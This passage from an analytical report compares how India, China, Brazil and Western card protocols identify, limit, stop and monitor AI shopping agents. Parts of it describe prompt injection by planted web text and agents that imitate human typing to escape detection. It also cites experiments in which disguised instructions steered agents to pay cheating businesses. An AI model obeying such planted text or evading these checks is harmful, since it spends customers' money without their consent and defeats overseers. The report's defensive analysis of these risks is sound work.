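4. NPCI passes the payment between the banks as usual.

The register would answer the first question, and the link to the account would answer the second. NPCI could answer the third only in part, because it could confirm that the household lets this agent buy groceries up to some amount, but not that the household wanted this brand of oil. 商傳媒 lists consent, mistaken purchases and liability among the problems that registration alone cannot solve.

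In China, Alipay and WeChat Pay must already verify each account holder's legal name. The August convention asks payment companies to explore adding KYA checks. Each company would run its own, so an agent that passed Alipay's checks might still have to pass WeChat Pay's. India plans instead to identify each agent once for the whole network.

Alipay had announced its own system a week before the convention. Crowdfund Insider's *Alipay Unveils Full-Stack Agentic Commerce Infrastructure in China* (2026) describes AHA (Agent Hub Access), a set of protocols that connects agents from different companies across phones, cars and other devices. A customer could ask a car's assistant for coffee, and the assistant could pass the order to Alipay's agent, Ah Bao, to arrange the purchase and payment. AHA limits each authorisation to a particular domain and keeps the companies' data separate. More than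 twenty companies have joined, including Huawei, Xiaomi and the carmaker BYD.

The handover is the useful part for an overseer because, if a phone's assistant passes an order to Alipay through a declared connection, Alipay can record which company's assistant sent it. Crowdfund Insider does not explain who certifies an agent under AHA or how Alipay would expel one, and the record's usefulness depends on these details.

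### AP2: a signature at each step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on digital signatures and needs no central register. The holder of a private key signs a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase involves five parties: the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, a credential provider such as a digital wallet, and a "trusted surface". The trusted surface is a screen that shows customers what they are about to approve and must run on ordinary code with no language model. AP2 calls its signed approvals "mandates", even when they cover a single purchase.

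Suppose the household wants its agent to buy groceries while everyone is out, and will pay by card:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One lists acceptable goods and shops, and the other sets conditions for the payment, such as a maximum amount. The trusted surface displays both, someone in the household confirms with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. Both mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
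2. The agent fills a basket, and the grocer signs the resulting checkout, with the rice, oil and lentils and the price.
3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this purchase, one for the goods and one for the payment. Each contains a hash of the signed checkout, a short code computed from its contents. If anyone changes an item or a price, the hash no longer matches.
4. The wallet checks the payment against the household's conditions and releases a token, a stand-in for the card number, for this purchase.
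5. The grocer checks the goods against the household's conditions and sends the token to its processor. The processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout.
6. The grocer and the processor each return a signed receipt.

| Document | Who signs it | Who checks it | What the signature proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open mandates** | The household through the trusted surface, or the agent's supplier on its behalf | Grocer for the goods; wallet, card network and processor for the payment | The signer vouches that the household approved these conditions for the agent with this key |
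| **Checkout** | Grocer | Grocer, when the agent returns it | The grocer offered these goods at this price |
| **Closed checkout mandate** | Agent, or the household if someone is present | Grocer | The signer accepted this exact basket |
| **Closed payment mandate** | Agent, or the household if someone is present | Wallet, card network and processor | The signer approved this payment for the same basket |
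| **Receipts** | Grocer for the checkout; processor for the payment | Agent; also the wallet and sometimes the network for the payment | The signer accepted or rejected the mandate |

Without the grocer's own signature, the agent could misreport the offer. UCP, the commerce standard that AP2 works with, requires the later signature to cover the grocer's, so the two parties cannot hold different versions of the order. The wallet receives the hash but not the shopping list. It could still work out a basket of three common items by trying likely combinations, so AP2 requires a type of signature that adds randomness before hashing to prevent this.

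How much an open mandate proves depends on who vouches for the household. AP2's *Agent Authorization* offers two models. In the first, an outside issuer that the grocer trusts gives the household a digital credential, which the household can use to authorise many different agents. In the second, the agent's supplier signs on the household's behalf. This is simpler, but each wallet and merchant has to decide whether to trust each supplier. It also makes the company whose agent may have made a mistake the main source of evidence about what the household approved. AP2 also allows one company to fill several or all of the five roles, and the signatures provide less independent checking as that company takes on more of them.

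AP2 is strong on authorisation but deliberately does little to identify the agent, leaving other standards to establish which agents are trustworthy. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in a message tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and tries to limit what it can do. A grocer using the first model can know that the household authorised the holder of a key without knowing whether that holder is a large company's assistant or a new program by an unknown developer.

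Mastercard and Google have developed a related standard, Verifiable Intent, which turns a customer's approval into evidence that a bank, network or shop can check without relying on another company's logs. They have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the way to define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent as the way to prove it.

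### Visa and Mastercard: is this an approved agent?

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay address the question AP2 leaves open by helping a shop recognise an agent that has registered with a card network. Visa's *Security and Trust* says the company vets AI partners through its own KYA process. Visa also issues payment tokens that work only for the authorised agent.

Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain the technical check for Cloudflare, an internet company that worked on both protocols and checks visitors on behalf of websites. Visa and Mastercard each keep a directory of their registered agents' public keys. When an agent visits a shop's website, it signs its request and states whether it has come to browse or to pay. Cloudflare then:

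1. finds the signature and gets the agent's public key from the directory, or from a copy it saved earlier;
2. checks that the signature has not expired;
3. checks that a one-time code in the request is new, so a thief cannot copy an old request and send it again;
4. checks that the agent has declared its purpose in the required form;
5. uses the public key to verify the signature.

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants that a valid signature shows the request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. The cryptography supports the first two claims, but the third depends on how well Visa vetted the agent.

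In Lohe and Allen's example, the signature also protects the website's name and the page address for one hour, but it doesn't cover the contents of the basket. An agent can also send information about the customer's account with the shop and about the payment, according to VentureBeat. The agent signs these separately but with the same private key, according to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*. All three signatures can therefore be valid even if only one key holder has confirmed the information, whereas AP2 requires separate signatures from the grocer and from whoever vouches for the household.

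A shop's check of an agent does not by itself inform the bank that issued the card, so the bank needs a marker in the payment message showing that an agent acted for the customer. EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind the standards for chip cards, said it may include such markers, which it calls "Agentic Transaction Indicators", and KYA in future publications. Its draft framework of 1 September concentrates on "Intent Services", a shared place where companies could register and look up what a customer has authorised. This would give companies a common reference point, because signed documents scattered among them do not easily show how much of a customer's permission an agent has already used.

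### Comparing the two designs

An NPCI register could cover every bank on UPI from one place, but at first it would not cover an agent that pays by card. Visa reaches much further in principle. Its *From bot to buyer* reports that more than 175 million merchant locations accept Visa cards, but online merchants still have to adopt the new checks or use a company such as Cloudflare that performs them. Visa says that the first specifications apply only to its own network. AP2's first version covers cards and other payments that the merchant collects, and UPI and Pix are on its roadmap.

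The Western standards are still changing. AP2 had cart, intent and payment mandates when PayPal explained it, but version 0.2 has replaced them with open and closed mandates for checkout and payment. Agarwal and Jones's *KYAPay Profile* proposed a common format for agents' identity and payment tokens, but a new draft had replaced it by June 2026. A shop that adopts a standard early may have to rebuild its checks, which gives smaller shops a reason to wait.

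What a thief gains depends on which credential they steal:

- **An AP2 mandate for one purchase.** It is useless for another basket, because the hash would not match.
- **An AP2 agent's private key and its open mandates.** The thief can buy only what the household's conditions allow, until the mandates expire. AP2's designers recommend the shortest workable period, and their examples last an hour.
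- **An AP2 supplier's signing key.** If the supplier vouches for its customers, the thief could forge their approval. Every wallet and merchant that trusts the supplier would be at risk, so AP2 requires the supplier to keep this key out of the agent's reach.
- **A Visa-approved agent's key.** The thief could pose as that agent at any website that relies on Visa's directory, but would also need a valid payment credential to buy anything.
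- **A credential from the UAP register.** Banks across UPI might accept the impostor. If NPCI also checks each customer's delegation, the thief could charge only customers who had linked that agent.

Mistakenly registering a fraudster's agent, like mistakenly approving a service, does more damage under the central design, because banks and customers across India would have reason to trust that agent. The Western arrangement is called "distributed", but not every shop investigates every agent, since Visa's directory is itself a central register on a smaller scale.

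An agent would be easiest to expel from UPI. If NPCI checked the register at each payment, removing one entry could stop the agent across UPI at once. Visa can delete an agent's key from its directory, but a website that saved a copy may keep accepting the key until the copy expires. Mastercard would also have to delete its own entry for the agent. AP2 has no common list of agents, which is partly why short expiry times matter so much.

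The costs fall on different people. NPCI would run one set of checks for the network, and its member banks might fund them directly or recover the cost through fees. In the West, every shop that wants to recognise agents has to check signatures or pay someone to do it. If 1,000 shops each assessed 20 agent suppliers, they would make 20,000 decisions, whereas a central system would need 20 registrations. Visa argues that merchants cannot build a separate connection for every AI platform, and that its protocol offers a practical shortcut. Visa has a commercial interest in this argument, but the arithmetic supports it. Alipay offers free computing, lower payment fees and subsidised transactions to merchants that adapt their services to agents, which absorbs some of their cost.

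On balance, a central register is better for finding the company behind an agent and for removing a dangerous agent quickly. AP2 gives better evidence of what the customer authorised and more tightly limits the damage from most thefts. India could have both if NPCI registered agents and also required signed mandates for their purchases. One of AP2's example mandates already lists a UPI account as a permitted way to pay.

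### Agents that look like their owners

All these designs depend on the agent identifying itself. A screen-operating agent can skip that step because it taps and types in an app as a person would. If it runs on the household's phone and has the UPI PIN, NPCI sees the right phone, account and PIN. If it uses the household's web browser and saved login, the grocer sees a returning customer. The agent doesn't need to break the register or forge a signature, because it uses the route that banks and shops built for people.

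A missing signature is therefore weak evidence, because the visitor could be a person, an old-fashioned bot or an agent whose maker never adopted the protocol. Websites have traditionally sorted automated visitors by internet address and by the label a browser sends to identify itself. Lohe and Allen warn that both can be false, and give no error rates for recognising unsigned agents. An agent on its owner's phone doesn't need to fake either, because it uses the owner's real address and browser.

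An agent is easier to detect when it runs on a remote computer, because it connects from an unfamiliar device or address. UPI's link between account and phone can block such an agent entirely. For agents on the phone itself, an app can look for unusual typing rhythms or for software that controls the screen. On Android, such software often works through accessibility services, which also help people with disabilities use their phones. An app that blocks those services will turn away some of the people who rely on them. Typing checks can also miss an agent, because its maker can add pauses and small errors to imitate a person.

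Even a fairly accurate detector of AI agents would raise many false alarms at UPI's scale. Suppose agents made one in every 1,000 of its 824 million daily payments, and a detector caught 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the payments people made themselves. It would flag about 9 million payments a day, of which only one in twelve would come from an agent. These rates are hypothetical, but most alarms will be false while agents are rare. A bank could therefore reasonably respond to an alarm by asking for a fingerprint, but not by closing the account.

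Concentration helps identify agents only if the operator controls the screen. Tencent can look for strange behaviour inside WeChat, and PhonePe and Google Pay can do so in their own apps, but NPCI receives a payment message only after the activity on the screen has ended. The phone's operating system is better placed than the apps because it can distinguish a touch on the screen from a command sent by software. One participant in Clifford Chance's roundtable expected the question of an agent's identity to depend on who owns the hardware. If so, phone makers will have considerable influence over which agents can work at all, as the dispute over ByteDance's Doubao phone and its screen-operating assistant has already suggested.

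AHA gives these companies a reason to cooperate. Crowdfund Insider reports that AHA covers five phone brands with more than 70 per cent of the market. If their assistants send orders through AHA instead of tapping through Alipay's app, Alipay will know that an agent is involved. But an agent whose maker failed Alipay's checks, or never applied, could still tap through the app.

A fingerprint or face scan is a more dependable barrier than guessing who is typing. An agent can enter a PIN it has learned, but it usually needs its owner for a fingerprint. AP2 bars language models from the trusted surface for a similar reason. If an agent could press the approval button there, the household's signature would not prove that a person had pressed it. This protection requires someone to be present when the agent receives its authority, and the bank can't use it to identify which agent prepared the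 purchase.

### A verified agent can still choose badly

Identifying an agent does not ensure that it makes good decisions. Every signature can be valid when the agent buys the wrong oil, even if a malicious product page persuaded it to. AP2's documentation acknowledges this risk, and the protocol relies on the customer's conditions to limit the loss.

Participants in Clifford Chance's roundtable worried that a technology platform's agent might favour the platform over the customer. Registering the agent would identify the platform but would not change its incentives. A national register could also encourage misplaced trust if customers took NPCI's approval of an agent as a recommendation of what it buys. NPCI could reduce that risk by publishing what it tested and when.

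## Limiting what an agent can spend, and stopping it

A spending limit works even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. If the household's agent orders ₹30,000 of cooking oil, the bank can refuse the payment for being over the limit, without finding out whether a malicious web page hijacked the agent or the agent misread "the usual". A limit can't catch a bad purchase for a normal amount, but it caps the total cost of bad purchases.

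### India: an allowance for the agent

UPI Circle began as a way for relatives to share an account. The account holder can let a second person request payments and then complete each one with a PIN, or let that person pay alone. NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024) set the limits for paying alone at ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 a month. A year later NPCI applied the same two limits to connected devices and software. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025) lists further precautions for them:

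- The account holder must approve the link with two-factor authentication, and the two devices must be physically close at that moment.
- For the first 24 hours, the new device or program can spend no more than ₹5,000 in total.
- One account holder can link at most five devices or programs.
- Before each debit, the customer's bank must check the identifiers of both the device and the user.

The rule about physical closeness suits a car or a smart speaker better than an agent that runs in a distant data centre. For such an agent, the rule would presumably have to apply to the phone or laptop that displays it.

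The monthly allowance also renews. Business Today's *BHIM introduces UPI Circle delegation for seniors* (2025) reports that a delegation to a person can last from one month to five years. If software gets the same terms, an agent its user has forgotten could spend ₹900,000 over five years without exceeding the monthly limit.

Reserve Pay has no such renewal. Razorpay's *UPI Reserve Pay* explains that the customer enters a PIN once to block up to ₹10,000 for as long as 90 days, and a business then takes several payments from that money without asking again. The money stays in the customer's account, but the customer can't spend it elsewhere. When it runs out, the customer has to enter the PIN again before the business can take more. Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Allow AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, reports a limit of about $105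 and says both the limit and the 90-day period may change for agents.

A full block of ₹10,000 lasts five weeks for a household that spends ₹2,000 a week on groceries, but it doesn't cap weekly spending, so an agent could spend it all in an afternoon. Blocking ₹2,000 at a time would be safer, but the household would have to enter a PIN every week, which brings back some of the work the agent was meant to remove.

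The pilot that put UPI payments into ChatGPT in October 2025 used both mechanisms. In Razorpay's (2025) example, a user asks for the ingredients of a Thai-style vegetable curry for four from the online grocer Bigbasket. The agent searches the grocer's catalogue and shows some options, the user confirms once, and the agent places the order. Because a person still approved the basket, the pilot did little to test the spending limits. Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI said that agents holding payment credentials and completing purchases alone were something to explore later.

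Reserve Pay's low ceiling is available to fewer people than UPI's size suggests. Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs* lists Paytm, Navi and BHIM as supported apps and marks PhonePe and Google Pay, the two largest, as "coming soon". The ceiling is also too low for many purchases, including many of the refrigerators and smartphones in Pine Labs' trial with Vijay Sales.

### China: a separate card for the agent

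In June 2026 Tencent connected WorkBuddy, its desktop AI agent, to WeChat Pay. Caixin's *Tech Brief (June 18)* (2026) reports that when a user asks for a nearby restaurant deal, WorkBuddy chooses one on Meituan and starts a payment from a dedicated "AI card", and the user gives the final confirmation on a phone. TechNode reports that Tencent has since opened the card to two other agent platforms, DeepSeek Harness and OpenClaw, and to more than 700 paid services. The card's money is separate from the user's main WeChat Pay account.

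Requiring confirmation on a second device protects the user because an agent that has taken over a computer still can't press a button on the phone. This protection is weaker if the agent also runs on the phone. Keeping separate money on a card still limits the loss in that case, because a hijacked agent can take only what is on the card, as long as the card doesn't refill itself from the main account. The user chooses how much to risk with the card, whereas Reserve Pay sets the same maximum for everyone.

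Users of Alipay's AI Pay confirm each order and can change or cancel it at any point with a single command, according to BNE Intellinews. But a command to the agent is an unreliable way to stop it if the agent has failed. The off switch that the August convention requires should therefore be in Alipay's ordinary settings, where it works without the agent.

### Brazil: the customer's own limits, and a fingerprint each time

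Brazilian institutions set daily Pix limits under the central bank's rules. Customers can ask to raise or lower these limits, but the institution may refuse an increase. The Central Bank of Brazil's *Instrução Normativa BCB 746* (2026), in force since 1 October, covers requests to change the daily limit for Pix Automático, the service for recurring charges. Customers can also register specific payees and set separate limits for them, so a cautious household could keep a low general limit and a higher one for its grocer.

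The same instruction revised the limits on contactless phone payments and on payments that an outside company starts without sending the customer to the bank's app. An agent would probably use the second kind. The instruction has no category for agents, so an agent's purchases and its owner's would count towards the same limits.

The Brazilian company Iniciador has built a service on that route. It connects to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link AI models to outside tools, and works like this:

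1. The agent proposes a payment by sending a Pix key or payment code and an amount.
2. Iniciador looks up the payee and shows the name and the amount on its own screen, which the agent does not control.
3. The customer approves with a fingerprint or face scan. A cryptographic key on the customer's device signs the approval.
4. The customer's bank checks the signature and sends the Pix.

The customer authorises the device once and never opens the bank's app, but must approve every payment. A hijacked agent can't move money by itself, but it can propose a payment to a plausible payee, and someone who approves ten payments a day may stop reading the names. Iniciador's claim that the design is immune to compromised agents is therefore too strong. Customers can also approve a payment up to 90 days in advance, and may have forgotten the reason for it by the time the money moves.

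### The most a hijacked agent could take

If an attacker gains control of an agent in India and nobody notices, the most the attacker can take is the customer's balance or the sum of the agent's spending limits, whichever is smaller. A limit that renews counts again in each new period until somebody intervenes.

One full Reserve Pay block exposes ₹10,000, so five would expose ₹50,000, or about $527. *NPCI Circulars*, an AI-generated index of the operator's rules, describes a limit of one active block per customer at each merchant, so the five would have to be with different merchants. But Pine Labs reports that banks currently allow only one block per customer in total, which limits the exposure to ₹10,000.

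An agent with the customer's phone and PIN is subject only to the ordinary UPI limits. AffairsCloud, a site for exam candidates, lists these as ₹100,000 a day for transfers to other people and up to ₹1,000,000 a day for payments to verified merchants in a few categories, such as investments and insurance. Banks may set lower limits.

| What the agent can use | Most it could take in one day | Most it could take in 90 days |
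|---|---|---|
| **One Reserve Pay block** | ₹10,000 | ₹10,000 |
| **Five Reserve Pay blocks** | ₹50,000 | ₹50,000 |
| **UPI Circle, one agent** | ₹15,000, or ₹5,000 on the first day | ₹45,000 from three monthly allowances |
| **Full access, transfers to people** | ₹100,000 | ₹9,000,000, or the balance if smaller |
| **Full access, verified investment or insurance merchants** | ₹1,000,000 | The balance, for nearly everyone |

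In one day, giving an agent full access puts ten times as much money at risk as a Reserve Pay block does, even if the agent only sends money to people. Over 90 days the ratio rises to 900, so for most customers the real limit is their bank balance.

Restricting whom an agent can pay also limits what an attacker can gain. An attacker with full access to an account can send cash to an accomplice. Reserve Pay sets money aside for specific merchants, according to Onmanorama's report on the ChatGPT pilot, so an attacker who hijacks a grocery agent can mostly just buy groceries. To turn the reserved money into cash, the attacker would have to resell the groceries or control the merchant.

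The closest Western equivalent to Reserve Pay is a capped virtual card, an extra card number with its own spending limit, which the issuer checks whenever a shop requests payment. With a ₹10,000 limit that doesn't renew, it puts about as much money at risk as one Reserve Pay block. The money also stays available until the agent spends it, and the customer can cancel the number without cancelling the main card. But a customer can just as easily set the limit at ₹200,000, and unless the issuer ties the number to one shop, a thief can try it anywhere. The virtual card is therefore better for careful customers, while Reserve Pay better protects people who accept whatever limit an app suggests.

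### Five places to stop an agent

The customer is usually the first to know that an order is wrong. With UPI Circle, the customer can remove one linked device or program in the payment app and leave everything else running. Cancelling a virtual card likewise blocks only payments made with that card.

It is less clear whether customers can revoke a Reserve Pay block themselves. According to *NPCI Circulars*, an October 2025 circular lets them do so and requires their banks to notify them of every debit. But Pine Labs tells businesses that customers will not find that option in their UPI app and must ask the merchant. *Reserve Pay*, a guide from the payment company Cashfree, does describe how merchants can release unused money or cancel the permission. Perhaps the apps haven't yet built the option that the circular gives customers. For now, the "instant revocation" that Razorpay promised for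 the ChatGPT pilot may depend on a merchant that has no reason to act quickly. An overseer could find out by trying to revoke a live block on a Sunday night and then attempting another debit.

**The company behind the app** can stop more agents at once. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can switch off a faulty version for every customer, whether they pay by UPI, Pix or card, which no bank or payment operator can do. It can't switch off a model that people have downloaded and run themselves, and it may be reluctant to interrupt a profitable service. A payment app can refuse requests from a particular agent, but only for payments made through that app.

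**The bank** can act automatically in the seconds before it debits the account. Since banks must check the device identifier on every UPI Circle payment, a bank could refuse payments from one linked device and still let its owner pay. If the agent operates the owner's phone, its payments carry the owner's identifiers, so the bank has to block both the agent and the owner. The RBI has acknowledged that instant payments leave little room to intervene or recover the money, so a stop that comes even a minute late can only prevent later payments.

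**The operator** can act across many banks, but it can target only what it can identify. Tencent should be able to disable one user's AI card, or disconnect OpenClaw from all the cards, without affecting anyone's main wallet. Brazil's central bank can block an account or a key, but this stops the owner as well as the agent. NPCI can remove a program from its list of authorised software for UPI Circle. However, Khaitan & Co describe being on that list as a condition for linking an agent, so agents that customers have already linked could keep making payments unless NPCI or the banks check the list again each time.

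**The regulator** has the widest reach but is the slowest to act. The Central Bank of Brazil treats the Pix rules as a contract with the participating institutions, so it can change them without the formal impact analysis that other Brazilian regulations need. Even so, its instruction on limits took effect 107 days after it was issued. An emergency order could come faster, but not fast enough to protect the first customers. The RBI's September decision on the UAP caused little disruption because the service had not launched and no customer relied on it yet. The same decision a year later might have stopped millions of ordinary purchases.

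The speeds below are rough estimates based on how the systems work.

| Who acts | How fast | The narrowest thing they can stop | What else may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer** | Seconds after noticing | One linked agent or virtual card | Nothing, unless the agent has full access |
| **AI company** | Minutes to hours after finding the fault | One version of a model, on every payment route | Good purchases by the same model |
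| **Bank** | Seconds, if it has a rule ready | One linked device | The owner's payments, if agent and owner share a phone |
| **Operator** | Minutes to days | One AI card on WeChat; one agent on UPI if banks check the list at every payment | The owner's payments on Pix |
| **Regulator** | Days to months | One kind of service | Every company that offers it |

It is therefore possible today to stop one agent for one customer, provided the agent has its own card or link, but stopping every agent that runs on a particular model is much harder. The same model can power dozens of products, and UPI Circle's identifiers cover the device and the user but not the model. If a widely used model had a flaw, NPCI would have to find out which agents ran on it before it could refuse their payments. Its planned register would help only if suppliers had to name the model and update the entry whenever they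 changed it. Chinese payment companies may find it easier to identify these agents, because under the convention they should consider the source of the model when they rate an agent's risk.

### The RBI's Stop Switch

On 23 November 2026 the RBI published draft rules that would give Indian customers several new controls. The rules are a response to fraud and would also affect AI agents, though they do not single agents out. The RBI is taking comments until 14 December, and the rules would apply from 1 July 2027 unless a bank adopts them earlier.

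Under the RBI's proposal, customers could set limits per payment, per payee, per day on one channel and per day across all channels (Business Standard, *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud*, 2026). They could also turn a channel off at certain hours, such as overnight. Mithun MK adds in *RBI draft* (The Pioneer) that these limits would override any higher limit set by the bank or payment system.

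Limiting the total across channels is an improvement, because the limit would still apply if an agent switched from UPI to a bank transfer. It still doesn't suit the grocery budget well, because a daily limit of ₹2,000 would allow ₹14,000 a week and would also stop the household from paying its rent. An agent needs its own limit, but the draft's limits apply to the customer's whole account.

The Stop Switch would block all future outward payments from the account at once. It would also block new mandates and attempts to add the account to another UPI app, so an attacker couldn't quickly find another way to take money. But IANS's *RBI proposes ‘Stop Switch’ for bank customers to block digital payments* (2026) quotes an exception for "ongoing recurring payment mandates and standing instructions". The RBI presumably wants to avoid unpaid electricity bills and insurance premiums when a customer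 uses the switch.

This exception could let an agent keep spending after a customer presses the Stop Switch. A Reserve Pay block is a permission that a customer gives in advance and a merchant uses repeatedly, so banks might classify it as an ongoing recurring mandate. If they do, the switch will stop the customer's own payments but not payments the agent makes from the block. UPI Circle payments don't seem to fall within the exception, so the switch should stop them. The RBI could remove the doubt by stating in the final rules that the switch also suspends any permission an AI agent can trigger.

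Turning payments back on is another weak point. MK reports that this would require authentication at least as strong as the customer used to turn them off. If a PIN is enough, an agent that knows the PIN can reverse the stop. A fingerprint would be safer.

The draft's third control would let a customer nominate a "trusted person" to approve transfers above a chosen amount. The bank would send that person the amount and the payee's details, and would reject the transfer if no approval came within an hour. This would be a good safeguard for an agent if the account holder acted as the trusted person. But the draft excludes UPI payments, payments to merchants and recurring mandates, so a shopping agent on UPI would never trigger it. The RBI also dropped an earlier proposal to delay certain high-value transfers by an hour, which would have given customers time to catch some of the worst mistakes.

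### Would a blocked agent just pay another way?

The main objection to all these controls is that an agent barred from one payment route will take another. The objection is stronger when an owner or a company wants the agent to keep paying, because they can supply a new method. A hijacked agent, however, can use only the payment methods it already has. If its owner gave it only a UPI Circle link, removing the link stops its payments. If the owner also gave it a card and an Alipay login, the owner has to stop all three and may forget one.

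Cards are the most realistic alternative. Banco do Brasil and Visa have made what The Paypers calls Brazil's first payment by an AI agent. In a controlled test on live systems, the agent paid with a customer's card within limits the customer had set, and the customer didn't have to approve every step. A Brazilian tired of giving Iniciador a fingerprint for each Pix could eventually let an agent pay by card instead. This would work equally well for flights, hotels, subscriptions and large online shops, but it would be little use for paying a market stall or a plumber who accepts only Pix.

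In India, UPI's ₹10,000 ceiling would not apply to the agent payments that Visa and Mastercard are preparing. Cardholders could still restrict an agent's spending, because the RBI has required banks since 2020 to let them turn card payments on and off and set their own limits. But overseers would lose UPI's guarantee that every customer has a low limit.

Stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency, suit a narrower set of purchases. In 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, introduced a protocol called x402 that lets software pay with them on the web. A website answers an agent's request with a price, the agent signs a payment, and the website delivers once the payment is valid. This works well for an agent that buys data or computing time from other software, perhaps for a fraction of a cent, but it can't replace UPI at a neighbourhood grocer. The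 agent's owner has to buy the stablecoins first, usually with a bank transfer or card, and the bank can see and refuse that payment.

Alipay is a much closer substitute for WeChat. Cheng (2026), in *Alipay wants more than a supporting role in the AI era*, describes a user who gets milk tea coupons through Alipay's Ah Bao in one conversation, much as WorkBuddy users get restaurant deals. Many users could move from WeChat to Alipay in a minute for tea, meals, taxis and cinema tickets. Alipay's AI payments are already widely used. LeoDex's *Ant Group launches AI Wallet, Token Pay to challenge WeChat dominance* (2026) reports that Alipay AI Pay handled 120 million transactions a week early in the year. Tencent can therefore protect its own users from a bad agent but can't keep that agent out of Chinese commerce. The central bank can keep it out because it regulates both companies.

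The most worrying substitute is the customer's own account. Someone who finds the approved route too restrictive can hand an agent the phone and the PIN, and the agent's exposure rises from ₹10,000 to at least ₹100,000 a day. A stricter limit can then make customers less safe on average. Suppose a share *s* of customers react to the ₹10,000 ceiling in this way. The average amount at risk in a day is:

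10,000 × (1 − *s*) + 100,000 × *s*

If a ceiling of ₹25,000 would keep everyone on Reserve Pay, it becomes the safer choice once *s* exceeds one in six, though that share is only illustrative. Few people would give up their PIN to avoid re-entering it every five weeks for groceries. Someone who wants an agent to book a cheap flight when one appears has a much stronger reason to do so, because a ₹10,000 block often won't cover the ticket. If NPCI revisits the ceiling for agents, it could keep ₹10,000 for groceries, allow larger blocks for a few kinds of merchant, and require a fingerprint for each payment above ₹10,000.

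## Monitoring agents through payment records

A ₹10,000 ceiling limits the losses from a bad agent but doesn't alert anyone to the problem. Payment records are an obvious place to look for bad agents, because every purchase creates a record and a few operators hold most of these records in India, Brazil and China. The records are much better evidence of fraud than of an agent's mistakes, because they begin only after the agent has chosen what to buy.

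### What a payment message contains

NPCI's *Unified Payment Interface API Technology Specifications* (2016) lists every field in a UPI payment request. NPCI may have added fields since, but the 2016 version gives a good idea of what its switch receives. The right-hand column gives hypothetical values for the household's ₹640 grocery order.

| Part of the message | What it holds | In the grocery order |
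|---|---|---|
| **Transaction** | Unique ID, time, type, short note, reference number, web address | A payment at 18:02 for order 5521 |
| **Payer and payee** | Names, payment addresses, account details, a code for the kind of business | The account holder and a grocer |
| **Device** | Phone number, location, internet address, operating system, app | The household's phone and payment app |
| **Amount** | Sum and currency | ₹640 |
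| **Approval** | Encrypted PIN or other credential, or a reference to an earlier approval | A reference to the household's mandate |
| **Risk scores** | Ratings from 0 to 100 by the payment provider and NPCI | Probably low |

The message has no field for what the household asked for, which products the agent considered, what it put in the basket or why. The reference number may be the grocer's order number, which can help an investigator find the basket if the grocer has kept the order and is willing to share it. An agent could write "rice, oil, lentils" in the note, but NPCI could not check that.

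The business code is more useful. If NPCI knew that a customer had authorised an agent only to buy groceries, it could use the code to flag a payment to a jeweller, but not the purchase of the wrong brand of oil from a grocer.

A Pix payment order uses pacs.008, a message format from an international standard for financial messages. The order identifies the payer, the payee, their institutions and accounts, the amount and the time, and has room for a short note. It can also carry an identifier that lets a shop match the payment to a purchase. About 40 per cent of Pix payments in 2025 started with a dynamic QR code, according to Banco Central do Brasil. A shop can generate such a code for a single sale, which makes the payment easy to match.

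Some payments that agents might make lack that link. Banco Central do Brasil's *Instrução Normativa BCB 743* (2026) requires the identifier to stay empty in a Pix Automático payment if a payment initiator generated the instruction. An investigator would then have to ask the initiator about the order, or match the payment by amount and time. Matching may not single out one order, because a large online grocer may receive several payments for the same amount within a minute.

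Tencent runs WeChat's chat, mini-program platform and wallet, so it could in principle link the household's request to the order and the payment, and notice that the assistant bought palm oil when someone had asked for sunflower oil. But it may not store or link these records. An overseer should ask Tencent how long it keeps requests to its assistant, whether each request shares an identifier with the resulting payment, and how much detail about the items bought the mini-program sends back.

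### How shopping agents fail

Researchers have tested agents in simulated shops, where each purchase can be compared with the best one available. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, gave every customer and business its own agent. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid. In the larger version, 100 customers chose among 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted up to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. A purchase missing any requested item or extra counted as worthless.

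The agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. These choices would not look odd in a payment record, which would show a normal sum going to a genuine restaurant but not the better offer that arrived a few seconds later.

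Some of the simulated businesses cheated, using fake awards or text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost entirely unaffected. The false instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business. An operator might notice this because the business's income from agents would jump, but a restaurant's income might jump in the same way after a glowing review.

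*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimates how much a product's position, price, rating and labels affect an AI agent's choice. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly changed these features across 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines.

The estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it (e^1.224 ≈ 3.4). The ratio was about 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agent to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. In a simpler test, where one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper product about 9 per cent of the time. A bank would see only that the customer had bought something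 at an ordinary price.

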